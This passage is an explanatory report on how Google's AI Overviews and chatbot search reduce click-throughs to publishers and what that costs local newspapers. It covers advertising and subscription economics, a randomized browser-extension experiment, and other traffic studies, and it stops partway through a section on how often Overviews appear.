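# Generative AI search summaries and the economic survival of local journalism

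## How local newsrooms earn money from readers who arrive by search

Generative AI search summaries are answers that a search engine or chatbot composes from web pages. The best known is Google's AI Overview, which usually appears at the top of the results page. News sites supply some of the text behind these answers. Local news sites, which cover a town, county or city region, also rely on search engines to send them readers, and their pages earn money only when somebody opens them. A visit that begins with a click on a search result is a search referral. When the summary answers the question and the searcher clicks on nothing, publishers call this a zero-click search.

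American local newspapers had been shrinking for almost two decades before Google launched AI Overviews in 2024. Calculating how much the summaries have cost them therefore requires knowing how much revenue a lost visit would have brought in and how much the newspapers had already lost before the launch.

### What a visit is worth

Newsrooms earn money from most visits through display advertising, the banners, boxes and videos that load around an article. Advertisers pay per thousand showings. Publishers measure the combined income from all the advertisements on a page as revenue per thousand page views, counting one page view each time a page loads. If a page carries five advertisements and each sells for $3 per thousand showings, the site earns $15 per thousand page views, or 1.5 cents per view. Sites sell some of this space directly to local businesses and fill the rest through automated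 auctions. Either way, advertisers pay only if the page loads. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found display advertising on at least 50.6% of the pages that AI Overviews cite, so publishers often lose advertising income when searchers don't click through.

Subscriptions bring in much more money per reader, but far fewer readers pay for them. The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) cites Pew Research Center figures showing that fewer than one in five Americans pays for news. The initiative, a research program at Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism, has tracked the loss of local newspapers since 2005. Many sites use a paywall, which lets visitors read a few articles or none before they have to pay.

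Publishers often quote a conversion rate of 0.6% for this business, but the figure measures the share of a site's readers who already pay. It comes from a 2022 study by the International News Media Association (INMA), a trade body. *Ranked*, a league table for the trade site Press Gazette (Majid, 2023), reports it as the median across 166 publishers in 33 countries and compares it with Press Gazette's own ratios of digital subscribers to monthly unique visitors. Gannett, the largest American newspaper chain, now called USA Today Co., had a similar ratio of 0.75%, based on the 1.5 million digital subscribers and about 200 million monthly readers reported in Digiday's *Media Briefing*.

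New subscriptions are much rarer. In Mather Economics' *Subscription Digital Audience Mini Benchmarking Report September 2022* (2022), the median publisher gained 470 subscriptions per million users in the first quarter of 2022 and 513 in the second, or about one for every 2,000 users. This rate is better for estimating what a site loses when visitors stop coming.

Newsletters matter mainly because they let a site reach readers again without a search engine. Scire (2022), writing for Nieman Lab, reported data from Piano, a company that sells paywall software, showing that 0.22% of anonymous visitors became subscribers, compared with 9.88% of registered ones. People who register are already keener readers, so the gap overstates the effect of collecting an email address. Still, *Everyone’s bracing for the search apocalypse. But are we all feeling fine?* (Grant, 2026) describes an August 2026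 poll of newspaper executives in which half named email, text messages or their own reader data when asked how they were responding to changes in search. But new readers have to find the site before they can sign up, and many find it through search.

Sponsorship depends least on the number of visits. A sponsor pays a fixed sum for its name on a newsletter, an event or a package of advertisements. The Henrico Citizen, a free news site in Virginia, offers small businesses packages worth $4,000. The county's economic development authority pays half, and the Citizen contributes the other half in kind (Metzger, 2025, *State of Local News Report*). Forty businesses took part in 2025. If each took one package, the authority paid $80,000, which a small site would struggle to earn from banner advertising.

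### How a print weekly differs

More than four in five American newspapers print fewer than three days a week, and Medill counts them as weeklies. A typical one sells print advertising to nearby shops, car dealers and churches. It also charges readers for copies, many of which it mails to them.

Local newspapers also carry public notices, which are announcements, such as those of budgets, hearings and foreclosures, that state law requires governments and courts to publish. The public body or the party to the case pays for the space, usually in a newspaper that meets rules on circulation and distribution. The Local News Initiative's *Methodology* describes this income as critical to small dailies and weeklies. Losing one county's notices can be enough to close a paper. The Aurelia Star in Iowa closed in February 2025 after the county board of supervisors voted not to carry public notices in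 it.

Newsrooms that print also pay for paper, printing, fuel and postage. The price of newsprint rose nearly 18% in the year to autumn 2026, according to the Local News Initiative, partly because American mills closed or stopped making it.

Weekly newspapers that earn nearly all their money in print, from sources such as foreclosure notices and grocers' full-page advertisements, do not lose that income directly to AI summaries. The summaries can reduce visits to a weekly's website, if it has one, and over the years they may weaken readers' habit of turning to the paper at all. If such a paper closes, the more likely causes are the loss of advertisers or public notices, printing bills, or the owner's retirement.

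### The decline up to 2025

In 2005 the United States had 8,891 newspapers (1,566 dailies and 7,325 others). By 2025 Metzger counted 5,419 (937 dailies and 4,482 others). News stories often give lower totals. *Some 50 million Americans live in places with either one or zero*, an Associated Press report (Bauder, 2025), gives 7,325 newspapers in 2005 and 4,490 in 2025, excluding dailies. Both sets of figures show a 39% decline.

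Advertising collapsed first, for reasons unrelated to generative AI. The number of newspapers and their revenue held fairly steady into the 2000s, but within a few years of 2005, the print advertising that had supported them for a century began to disappear. Classified advertisements, the short paid listings for jobs, cars and apartments, moved to websites such as Craigslist that charged little or nothing. Retailers followed their customers to search engines and social networks.

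The combined print circulation of dailies and weeklies also fell, from about 120 million copies in 2005 to about 38 million in 2025, by Metzger's estimate, although many small papers report their own unaudited numbers. Newspaper employment fell 75%, from 365,460 workers in 2005 to 91,550 in 2024. That is a steeper decline than in the number of titles, so many of the papers that still publish have far fewer staff than before.

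As papers weakened, chains bought them. The number of separate owners fell from 3,995 to just under 1,900 over the two decades. GateHouse's parent company bought Gannett in 2019 and took its name, combining the two largest chains of 2005. The investment firm Alden Global Capital assembled another large group through MediaNews. Chains often merged neighboring titles to save money. Around Boston, Gannett folded most of its suburban papers into one website. By 2025 the pattern had changed. The ten largest companies had controlled only a tenth of the papers that vanished in the previous year, and most of the rest had belonged to small chains and independent owners. Four Minnesota papers that closed together in May 2025 said their combined revenue no longer covered their expenses.

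Newspaper websites were supposed to make up some of the loss, and for several years Facebook sent them a large share of their readers, but it then gave local news less prominence. Medill's researchers found that monthly page views fell by more than 45% on average over four years at the 100 largest newspapers whose web traffic the measurement firm Comscore tracks. Only 11 of the papers gained page views. Metzger names three causes in Bauder's report: unusually high readership during the pandemic, which inflated the starting point; Facebook's retreat; and generative AI in search. These data are not enough to determine how much each contributed, but AI Overviews did not exist for more than half of the period, so they cannot explain the decline in that time.

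By 2025, 212 of the country's 3,144 counties were news deserts, Medill's term for a county with no locally based source of news. Closures accelerated in 2026.

### How Google builds an AI Overview

The process starts with an ordinary query. Google's own example is a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds.

Google's systems then decide whether to show an Overview. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), the generated text should add something beyond the usual results, and Google should have high confidence in its quality. Google tries to keep Overviews away from highly sensitive or dangerous topics, and they may not appear for breaking news, where the facts can change by the minute. Google does not publish its exact criteria, so outsiders have to infer them. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending American queries through Google between March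 13 and April 21, 2026, and an Overview appeared for 13.7% of them. This share, called the activation rate, was 64.7% for queries in the form of a question, 84.3% for questions beginning with "how", and 7.5% for queries about politics.

Those rates describe popular national searches, more than half of them about sports, and may not hold for the searches that lead people to a small-town paper. But they suggest that a report on last night's fire is probably safer than a page explaining how to appeal a property-tax bill. Metzger makes a similar observation about product reviews and "evergreen" articles (those that stay useful for months), which are among a news site's biggest earners.

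When Google shows an AI Overview, it fetches current pages at the time of the question, a step called retrieval. Its model may split the question into several related searches and run them at the same time, which Google calls "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners. A question about lawn weeds might lead to searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". These searches use the same index and ranking systems as ordinary results. A page qualifies only if it is in that index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, a short extract of its text. The site must also be included in Google's AI features through Search Console, the company's dashboard for site owners.

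A version of Gemini, Google's large language model, then writes an answer from the retrieved pages, and Google adds links to pages that support it. The median Overview in the study by Xu and colleagues had eight links. Nearly 30% of the websites cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query, so a high ranking does not guarantee a citation. The answer normally appears above the ordinary results. Searchers cannot turn the feature off, but Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* explains that they can choose a "Web" filter after searching to see only links.

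AI Mode is a separate page that replaces the results list with a conversation with the model. Google introduced it in March 2025 as an experiment for volunteers. It generates answers to far more queries than AI Overviews do, and it accepts follow-up questions, keeping the context of earlier ones. The two features may use different models and techniques, according to Google's *AI features and your website*, so the same question can bring up different links in each. On a phone, a searcher can type a follow-up beneath an Overview and enter AI Mode without returning to the results list.

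Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can answer from what their models learned in training, without consulting any web page, in which case there may be no source to link to. Many can also search the web and cite what they find, which makes them more like AI Mode. People have to choose to open a chatbot, whereas Google shows AI Overviews to people doing ordinary searches. By July 2025, Google said more than 2 billion people saw Overviews.

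All of these products let a reader get the facts in an article without loading the page that holds the newsroom's advertisements, paywall and newsletter form.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a local news site has 1,000,000 page views a month, gets a third of them from search, and earns $15 in advertising per thousand views. The $15 rate is assumed to keep the arithmetic simple, and real rates vary widely. The one-third share is on the high side, since two-thirds of the executives in the poll that Grant describes put Google's share of their traffic at a third or less. Suppose, too, that the site loses 40% of its search visits and that each lost visit would have produced the average number of page views.

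Search then accounts for about 333,000 page views a month, and the site loses about 133,000 of them. At $15 per thousand views, the loss is $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year, out of total advertising income of $180,000. A site ten times larger loses $20,000 a month.

If a reporter costs $60,000 a year, again an assumed figure, the smaller site has lost enough money to employ two-fifths of a reporter, and the larger one enough to employ four. A newsroom of three cannot lay off part of a reporter, so it may leave a vacancy open, cut a freelancer or drop a print edition. Its costs also do not fall with its visits, because a reporter spends the same evening at the school board whether 200 people read the story or 20,000.

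Losing search traffic also reduces subscription revenue, and this loss grows each month. If each missing reader would have viewed two pages, the smaller site has about 67,000 fewer visitors a month. At one new subscription per 2,000 visitors, roughly the rate that Mather Economics found, it gains 33 fewer subscribers each month. If each would have paid $10 a month and nobody would have cancelled, the monthly loss from subscriptions equals the loss from advertising by the sixth month and is twice as large by the twelfth.

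| Illustrative loss | Site with 1 million monthly page views | Site with 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Page views lost per month | 133,000 | 1,333,000 |
| Advertising lost in a year | $24,000 | $240,000 |
| New subscriptions lost per month | 33 | 333 |
| Subscription income lost in the first year | $26,000 | $260,000 |
| Total as a number of reporters at $60,000 | 0.8 | 8.3 |

Applying INMA's 0.6% to 67,000 visitors gives about 400 subscribers, which is a full year's loss at the Mather rate. Treating that as a monthly loss would overstate the damage twelvefold.

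The subscription estimate is probably still too high. Some subscribers cancel within months, and people who arrive from a search, read one article and leave are less likely to subscribe than the average visitor. Many live outside the county and have no reason to pay for its news. If searchers subscribe at half the average rate, the estimated subscription loss halves.

The advertising estimate changes in proportion to its assumptions. At $5 per thousand page views, the smaller site loses $667 a month, and at $30 it loses $4,000. The assumed 40% loss of search visits needs the most caution. It is close to the 38% drop in organic clicks (clicks on unpaid results) that a randomized experiment attributed to AI Overviews, but many searches don't bring up an Overview. A site would lose 40% of all its search visits to Overviews only if the effect reached nearly every search that sends it readers.

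## The experiment that hid AI Overviews from searchers

Agarwal and Sen (2026) reported the 38% drop in organic clicks in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, an experiment that randomly assigned who saw the summaries. Most earlier studies had compared traffic before and after Google launched the summaries, or searches that brought up a summary with searches that did not. Both comparisons can mislead, because traffic changes for many reasons over a year, and the questions that bring up an Overview may be ones that people would have answered by glancing at the results page anyway.

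### How it worked

Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer they didn't use only for surveys. They installed an extension, a program that runs inside Chrome and can record and alter the pages it displays. The extension checked the previous 20 days of browsing and screened out people who rarely used the web. Of the 3,710 people who began the screening, 1,065 took part, according to the trade site PPC Land. Agarwal and Sen also removed 19 people who were paid to rate search results for Google.

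Software randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups for two weeks. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For 374 others, the extension deleted any AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the remaining results up. It sent the last 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

The extension also identified which searches would have produced an Overview in the group that never saw one. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare those searches with the ones that showed an Overview in the other group. They could also use searches that produced no Overview as a check, since the extension had hidden nothing in them and the two groups should behave the same.

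Participants might have behaved differently if they had known that something was missing from their search pages, but few seem to have noticed. More than 95% of those in the first two groups said afterwards that they had seen no change or were not sure.

Agarwal and Sen filed their plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), the day before recruitment began. It listed the outcomes and most of the subgroups they would examine, which made it harder to report only favorable results later. They recruited fewer than the 1,500 people they had hoped for. But they had calculated that 125 per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks, so the shortfall matters little for the main result, though more for the subgroups.

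### What changed when the Overviews disappeared

According to the April draft, Google generated an Overview for about 42% of the 70,132 searches by the two main groups. That is three times the rate Xu and colleagues found for trending queries, probably because everyday searches include more questions and fewer lookups of sports scores.

| April draft | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
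| **Searches that triggered an Overview** | | |
| Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no organic click | 72% | 54% |
| Advertisement clicks per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Searches that triggered no Overview** | | |
| Organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no organic click | 50% | 47% |

In the first row, searches produced 0.61 clicks each without Overviews and 0.38 with them, a difference of 0.23. The feature therefore reduced clicks by 38%, and if Google removed it, publishers' current clicks from these searches would grow by about 60%.

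The latest revision, from June, moved the two rates slightly further apart, to 0.37 with the Overview and 0.62 without it. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports this as a 39.8% fall, which means that hiding the Overview raised the rate by about 66%. The share of searches with no organic click was 54% without the Overview and 73% with it, an increase of 34.5%. The 39.8% and 34.5% replace the April draft's figures of 38% and 33%.

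More than half of these searches ended without an organic click even when the extension hid the Overview, so AI does not cause all zero-click searches. Of every 73 zero-click searches in the control group, about 19 were due to the Overview.

Advertisement clicks did not change measurably, although there were so few that the experiment could have missed a small effect. More searches might have made up for the lost clicks, but people who saw Overviews did not search noticeably more often. The control group, which saw Overviews, averaged 98 searches per person over the two weeks, and the group without them averaged 93. That difference is well within the margin of error, which is at least ten searches in either direction.

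For a publisher, the fall in clicks across all searches matters more than the fall on searches with an Overview. Participants made 0.64 organic clicks per search with Overviews hidden and 0.52 with them shown, a drop of 19%. Some of that gap comes from searches that had no Overview in either group, where the difference is probably chance. Without that difference, the drop is about 16%. If searches leading to a local news site resembled these, the smaller site in the earlier example would lose about $800 a month in advertising revenue instead of $2,000.

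#### Where the clicks went missing

In the April draft, almost the whole effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. In those searches, people averaged 0.32 clicks per search with the Overview and 0.60 without it. When the Overview appeared lower on the page, the averages were 0.68 and 0.69. However, Google chooses the position, so the two sets of searches may differ in other ways, and moving every Overview down the page might therefore not restore all the lost clicks.

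The highest-ranked results lost the most clicks to AI Overviews, so publishers that rank first for a question have the most to lose when Google starts answering it. Hiding a top-of-page Overview roughly doubled clicks on the first result, from 0.12 to 0.23 per search.

The June revision also divides searches by purpose. Informational searches, in which people want to find something out, made up 71% of the total, and hiding Overviews added 0.26 clicks per search. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect on searches for a particular website or on searches by people ready to buy or do something. Both types were much rarer, so an effect would have been harder to detect.

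AI Overviews reduced clicks about equally among men and women. They reduced clicks more among people over 37 than among younger people, and more among people who were more comfortable with AI tools.

#### Whether searchers were better off

At the end of the two weeks, participants rated their experience of Google on five-point scales. Scores for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it were around 4 out of 5, and were almost identical whether or not participants had seen Overviews.

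The survey is weaker evidence than the click counts. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, an interview with Seufert, Agarwal accepted that people might enjoy a small convenience and not remember it two weeks later. Such a survey could miss benefits like saved time. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites two randomized experiments in which search tools built on language models halved the time people spent on a task, with similar accuracy to ordinary search as long as the model was right. The survey shows that people barely missed the Overviews, though the Overviews may still have been useful.

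### The AI Mode group

Many of the people sent to AI Mode dropped out. Some uninstalled the extension, and others added a second one that forced Google to show plain web links, which Agarwal and Sen also counted as dropping out. The other two groups had similar, much lower dropout rates.

Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but they don't stay alike if people leave one group because of what they saw there. The people still using AI Mode after two weeks were probably those who disliked it least, so Agarwal and Sen treat this part of the experiment as exploratory.

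Participants who stayed with AI Mode made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group. The gap per question may be wider, because a conversation in AI Mode counts as one search no matter how many follow-up questions it contains. But the people who stayed may seldom click on links anyway, which would exaggerate the gap. Satisfaction averaged 2.9 out of 5 for AI Mode and 4.0 for the control group. The AI Mode score would probably have been lower if the people who left had answered.

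The AI Mode group's responses also suggest that the survey could detect a strong reaction, which makes the lack of difference between the other two groups more believable.

### How other studies compare

*Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites a second randomized experiment, by Stephanie Wang and colleagues, that also found about 40% fewer clicks on searches with an Overview. Two non-randomized studies produced quite different numbers, mostly because they measured different things.

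#### Pew's browsing panel

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) followed 900 American adults who let the Pew Research Center record their web browsing in March 2025. Pew recruited its panel by postal address to make it representative of the country, whereas Agarwal and Sen's paid volunteers were not a representative sample.

About 18% of searches produced an Overview. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only 1% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

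A fall from 15% to 8% is a relative drop of 47%. The closest measure in the experiment, the share of searches with at least one organic click, fell from 46% to 27%, a relative drop of 41%. The relative drops are similar, although the experiment's percentages are much higher.

Pew's method probably explains some of the difference in levels. The researchers repeated people's searches on April 10 and 11, ten days to six weeks later, rather than saving the original results pages. They then checked whether the next page each person had visited appeared in the new results. If a page someone had clicked on had since dropped out, Pew recorded that person as leaving Google for another site, so it would have undercounted clicks. The delay also means that some searches labeled as having an Overview may not have had one in March. Such random errors usually make two groups look more alike, so they are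 unlikely to have created the gap.

The larger problem is that the searches that bring up Overviews differ from those that don't. Longer queries and questions brought up Overviews more often, and such searches might have led to fewer clicks even without Overviews. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits, and still found a significant difference. They could not adjust for what the searcher wanted, and they do not claim that Overviews caused the whole gap.

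#### Wikipedia's language editions

In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) estimated the effect of Overviews using Wikipedia, which publishes its traffic figures and has many articles in several languages. Google made Overviews standard for American users in May 2024, before most other countries had them. The researchers compared visits from search engines to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles, before and after that date, then repeated the comparison with the French versions. If traffic to the different editions would otherwise have followed the same trend, any gap that opened afterwards measures the effect of Overviews.

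English search traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German and by 4.82% relative to French. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

Xu and colleagues cite the same study for a fall of 15%. That estimate comes from the version of April 21, 2026, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan have since revised it to about 5%, which is the figure to cite now. The April version counted all page views, not only those from search, for 52,262 English articles and compared them with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese versions up to August 2024. The current version counts only visits from search engines and covers about ten times as many articles. Southern (2026) reported the revised figure in September in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*.

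Even the new estimate depends on the comparison language. Using Japanese gives a fall of 16.5%, although Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan give this figure less weight because the Japanese edition has a different audience and the comparison covers a shorter period. The new estimate is also fairly sensitive to the assumption of matching trends. It would no longer be statistically clear if the English and German trends had drifted apart after the launch by much more than 40% of their largest movement before it. For French, the limit is 35%.

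The Wikipedia study's 5% fall is consistent with the experiment's 40%. The experiment measured what happens when a person sees an Overview, while the Wikipedia study averaged over everyone who reached an English article from a search engine, including readers in other countries and people whose searches produced no Overview. If 18% of searches showed an Overview, as in Pew's panel, and those searches yielded 40% fewer clicks, total clicks would fall by about 7%. Including readers outside the United States would make the average fall smaller still. Overviews have since become much more common, rising from 15% to 43% of American searches in the year to mid-2026, according to figures Liu cites from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic.

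### Whether chatbot users search less

Chatbots can also reduce visits to publishers by replacing the search itself. An experiment that hides Overviews cannot measure that loss, because someone who asks a chatbot instead never reaches a results page.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) examined the desktop browsing of 45,386 American households between October 2024 and July 2025. After a household began using ChatGPT regularly, its searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly and then declined. Compared with households that had not yet started, they were down by about 39% of their earlier average 20 to 30 weeks later.

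However, households choose when to start using a chatbot, and the reason they start, such as a new job or course, may also have changed how much they searched. Shi and colleagues therefore studied a change that users did not choose. On February 5, 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. People who had already been using ChatGPT without an account began using it more, compared with users of Google's Gemini, but the researchers detected no overall change in their ordinary searches.

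Households that had searched little before the experiment cut back by 3.7 searches a week, or 36%. The estimated change for heavier searchers was positive but too imprecise to support a conclusion. Because heavier searchers account for more of the searches, a large percentage drop among light searchers may not reduce total visits by much.

In earlier studies, Nicolas Padilla and colleagues found that searches declined after households took up language models in 2022 and 2023, while Samira Gholami and colleagues found a short-lived rise. Shi and colleagues found both patterns in the same households, with the rise coming first. PPC Land attributed a 9.4% fall in traditional searches to wider access to ChatGPT's search in a headline. That figure apparently comes from an earlier version of the paper and does not appear in the November 2026 version.

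Shi and colleagues recorded a visit to an outside website in only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The comparison is rough because a session can include several questions and many people use ChatGPT for tasks, such as drafting a letter, that would never have led to a news site. Websites that depend on advertising also received a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, which is especially bad for free local news sites.

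### Google's objections

Google has challenged this research on its methods and on its assumption that all clicks are worth the same.

Google dismissed Pew's study, in a statement quoted by PPC Land, as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The complaint has some force against Pew's study, which compares different searches with each other. It has much less against Agarwal and Sen, who compared searches that would all have produced an Overview and randomly assigned who saw it. Google has also disputed the use of referrals to measure the effect on Wikipedia, according to Southern. Referrals are a narrow measure that doesn't capture what readers gain from a quick answer, but they are the right measure for the advertising income a publisher loses when a visit doesn't happen.

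The second objection is that publishers mainly lose visitors who would have left within seconds. Liz Reid, who runs Google's search products, described clicks from pages with an Overview as "higher-quality clicks", meaning that the people who still click are more interested in what they find.

In their June revision, Agarwal and Sen tested whether Overviews mostly remove careless clicks by tracking what people did on the sites they clicked on. They measured how often people pressed the back button to return to the results, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. If the idea were right, the remaining visits should have been more engaged on average than those of people who saw no Overviews. None of the three measures differed meaningfully between the groups.

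The tests do not rule out every version of Google's claim. Agarwal and Sen could not see whether visitors later bought something or subscribed. They also report that links inside Overviews produced only about 8% of clicks, too few to judge separately, so people who clicked those links may be unusually keen. Sen told Seufert that Google might be measuring something else or using a much larger sample, and that the researchers would welcome its data.

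But a publisher that gets 39.8% fewer clicks from these searches breaks even only if each remaining click is worth about 66% more. A gain that large would probably have shown up in at least one of the three measures.

### Phones, local news and long-run habits

The extension worked only in Chrome on desktop computers, so the experiment did not measure the effect on phones. That effect could well be larger, because an Overview fills more of a small screen and, as Chapekis and colleagues note, a phone may show none of the Overview's sources until the searcher taps "Show more". But people may also use their phones for different kinds of searches, such as looking up a shop's opening hours, and the experiment cannot show which difference matters more.

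Agarwal and Sen also did not estimate the effect on local news. A thousand people make too few visits to any one type of publisher in two weeks, and Sen told Seufert that they lost statistical power as soon as they divided the sample. Local newspapers might lose less than the average site because some of their readers type the paper's name into Google, and the experiment found no clear effect on searches for a particular website. Google may also not show Overviews for breaking news. But a guide to voting or property taxes answers the kind of informational question that lost the most clicks. The participants were 38 on average, and a newspaper with an older audience could also lose more. Publishers' own traffic records are better evidence on local papers, although they cannot isolate the effect of Overviews as cleanly.

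Two weeks is also a short time to judge a habit. About 60% of participants kept the extension after they were paid, and Agarwal and Sen swapped the two main groups among them, so that people who had seen Overviews lost them and the others got them back. Sen told Seufert that the results were consistent in both periods. People evidently adjust quickly to what is on the page, but that is little evidence of how they will search after several years.

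Sen can imagine people learning to scroll past the summaries, or moving to AI Mode and clicking even less. Figures from marketing companies do not show which is happening. The trade publication AdExchanger cites Semrush data showing that the share of searches with an Overview that ended without a click fell from more than 45% to 38% between January and October 2025. Ahrefs, which also sells search data, estimated that an Overview reduced clicks on the top-ranked page by 34.5% in an April 2025 study and by 58% in one published the following February. Throughout this period, Google was changing which searches produced an Overview, so neither trend necessarily reflects a change in people's habits.

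The total effect will also grow if Google shows Overviews more often. If the share of searches with an Overview rose from 42% to 60%, the April draft's click rates imply that the loss of clicks across all searches would rise from about 16% to about 22%, assuming the additional Overviews had the same effect as the existing ones. The experiment cannot test that assumption or show how publishers would respond to years of lower traffic, because it hid Overviews from only a few hundred people while websites operated as usual.

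## How much search traffic local newspapers have lost, and how much AI explains

Publishers' traffic records cover phones, small websites and several years of change, none of which the browser experiment measured. Since 2024, publishers have lost about a fifth to three-fifths of their search visits, depending on their size. AI Overviews probably account for less than half of the loss at most local newspapers, because many searches that lead to local news do not produce an AI Overview.

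The best measure would be a count of search visits to American local newspapers, but Grant, writing for the Lenfest Institute for Journalism in August 2026, had not yet seen one. The closest substitutes are records of search visits to publishers of all kinds and records of visits to local papers from all sources.

### Search visits

The best-known figures come from Chartbeat, a company whose software counts page views on thousands of client websites worldwide. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* reports that over two years, visits from search engines fell by 60% at small publishers (1,000 to 10,000 page views a day), 47% at medium-sized ones and 22% at large ones (more than 100,000 page views a day). A site with a million page views a month, like the smaller one in the earlier example, is medium-sized.

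Chartbeat's clients include health, food and gardening sites as well as newspapers, so its small publishers are not necessarily local ones. It is also unclear what period the figures cover. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) labels the same three figures as year-over-year changes, which would make the decline about twice as fast. Axios and Grant both give the period as two years, and the comparisons below use that period.

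*Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites Chartbeat data showing that Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's drop. If the earlier drop was 20%, publishers lost about 52% of these referrals over the two years.

Samples limited to news sites give similar results. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports that visits from Google Search to more than 2,500 news sites worldwide fell by 33% in the year to November 2025. Search visits to the 50 largest news sites in the United States fell by 42% between July 2024 and July 2026, according to Tobitt's *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third* (2026). The decline among large sites may be steeper, because Tobitt chose the 50 largest as of July 2026, which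 excludes any that had shrunk too much to qualify.

### All visits to local papers

The local records count visits from every source. The Local Media Consortium, a cooperative of hundreds of local publishers, puts the losses at 25% to 50%. Its chief executive, Fran Wills, applies this figure to traffic in general and gives no period in AdExchanger's *Local Publishers Hit By AI Traffic Drops Collaborate For Revenue Relief*, although Grant lists it among losses of search referrals. The figure covers local media companies, including broadcasters.

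Medill's series for 100 large newspapers and the local rankings that Nieman Lab compiles from Similarweb's estimates also count traffic from every source. Culpepper (2026), in *Traffic is declining for local newspapers*, found that traffic to the most-visited local sites was lower in July, August and September 2026 than a year earlier. Visits to PennLive, the website of the Patriot-News in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, fell from about 12.5 million in August 2025 to 8.2 million in August 2026.

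Visits to some small papers rose sharply in a single month. The Cape Coral Breeze, a Florida weekly, more than doubled its visits in August with a contest in which readers voted for local businesses. The Cornell Daily Sun, a student newspaper, gained a million visits in September after it broke the story of a lawsuit. Visits to the Bozeman Daily Chronicle in Montana rose by 49% in the month it launched a new website. Swings this large make it hard to detect how a change in search affects any one small paper.

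| Source | Sites | Period | What it counts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Small, medium and large publishers worldwide | Two years | Search visits | −60%, −47%, −22% |
| Abu-Fadel | Hundreds of publishers | July 2025 to July 2026 | Google Search visits | −40% |
| University of Oxford | Over 2,500 news sites worldwide | November 2024 to November 2025 | Google Search visits | −33% |
| Tobitt | 50 largest US news sites | July 2024 to July 2026 | Search visits | −42% |
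| Tobitt | 50 largest US news sites | July 2024 to July 2026 | All visits | −37% |
| AdExchanger | Local media companies | Not given | All traffic | −25% to −50% |
| Medill | 100 large US newspapers | Four years | All page views | More than −45% |
| Culpepper | PennLive | August 2025 to August 2026 | All visits | −34% |

### Losses outside search

News sites have also lost many visits that didn't come from search. At the 50 largest American sites, search supplied 32% of visits in July 2024 and 30% two years later. Since total visits fell by 37%, visits from other sources must have fallen by about a third. AI Overviews appear on the search results page, so they could have contributed to that loss only indirectly, for instance if fewer people discovered a site through search and later returned to it directly.

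Starting the comparison in July 2024 exaggerates the decline. That month a gunman wounded Donald Trump, Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race, and visits to these 50 sites reached their highest level in Tobitt's three-year series. Total visits were down about 22% compared with July 2023. Similarweb data in Flynn and Fischer's *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (2026) show that traffic to top news sites peaked in November 2024, the month of the election, and had fallen 30% by August 2026.

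Newspapers were already losing visits before Google launched AI Overviews. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) found that traffic to 30 large newspaper websites dropped in early 2023 and stayed lower. Until May 2024, search visits held steady and the decline was in direct visits, which begin when a reader types a site's address or opens a bookmark. After that, both fell.

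The later fall in search visits fits the launch of AI Overviews that month, although Google also made a broad change to its ranking system in August 2024. The earlier fall in direct visits needs another explanation. It began soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but readers were also moving to social media and to individual writers and video makers, and Zhao and Berman's data do not separate these causes. The sites they studied are also much bigger than those of most local papers, with a median of about 3.6 million visits a day.

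Total page views for Chartbeat's clients fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Chartbeat considers normal after a year of major elections. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that direct traffic grew, as did "dark social", which is visits from emails, apps and private messages that leave no record of their source.

Page views can also stay steady while visits fall, if people read more pages per visit. On news sites in Chartbeat's network, the share of page views that began on another page of the same site was about 38% in 2024 and has been about 41% since November 2025. That may explain some of the difference from Tobitt's figures, which count visits.

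### How often searchers see an Overview

Estimating AI's part in these losses requires knowing how often AI Overviews appear in the searches that lead to a local paper. Studies have reported overall rates of 14%, 18% and 42%, which differ mainly because the studies counted different kinds of searches at different times.

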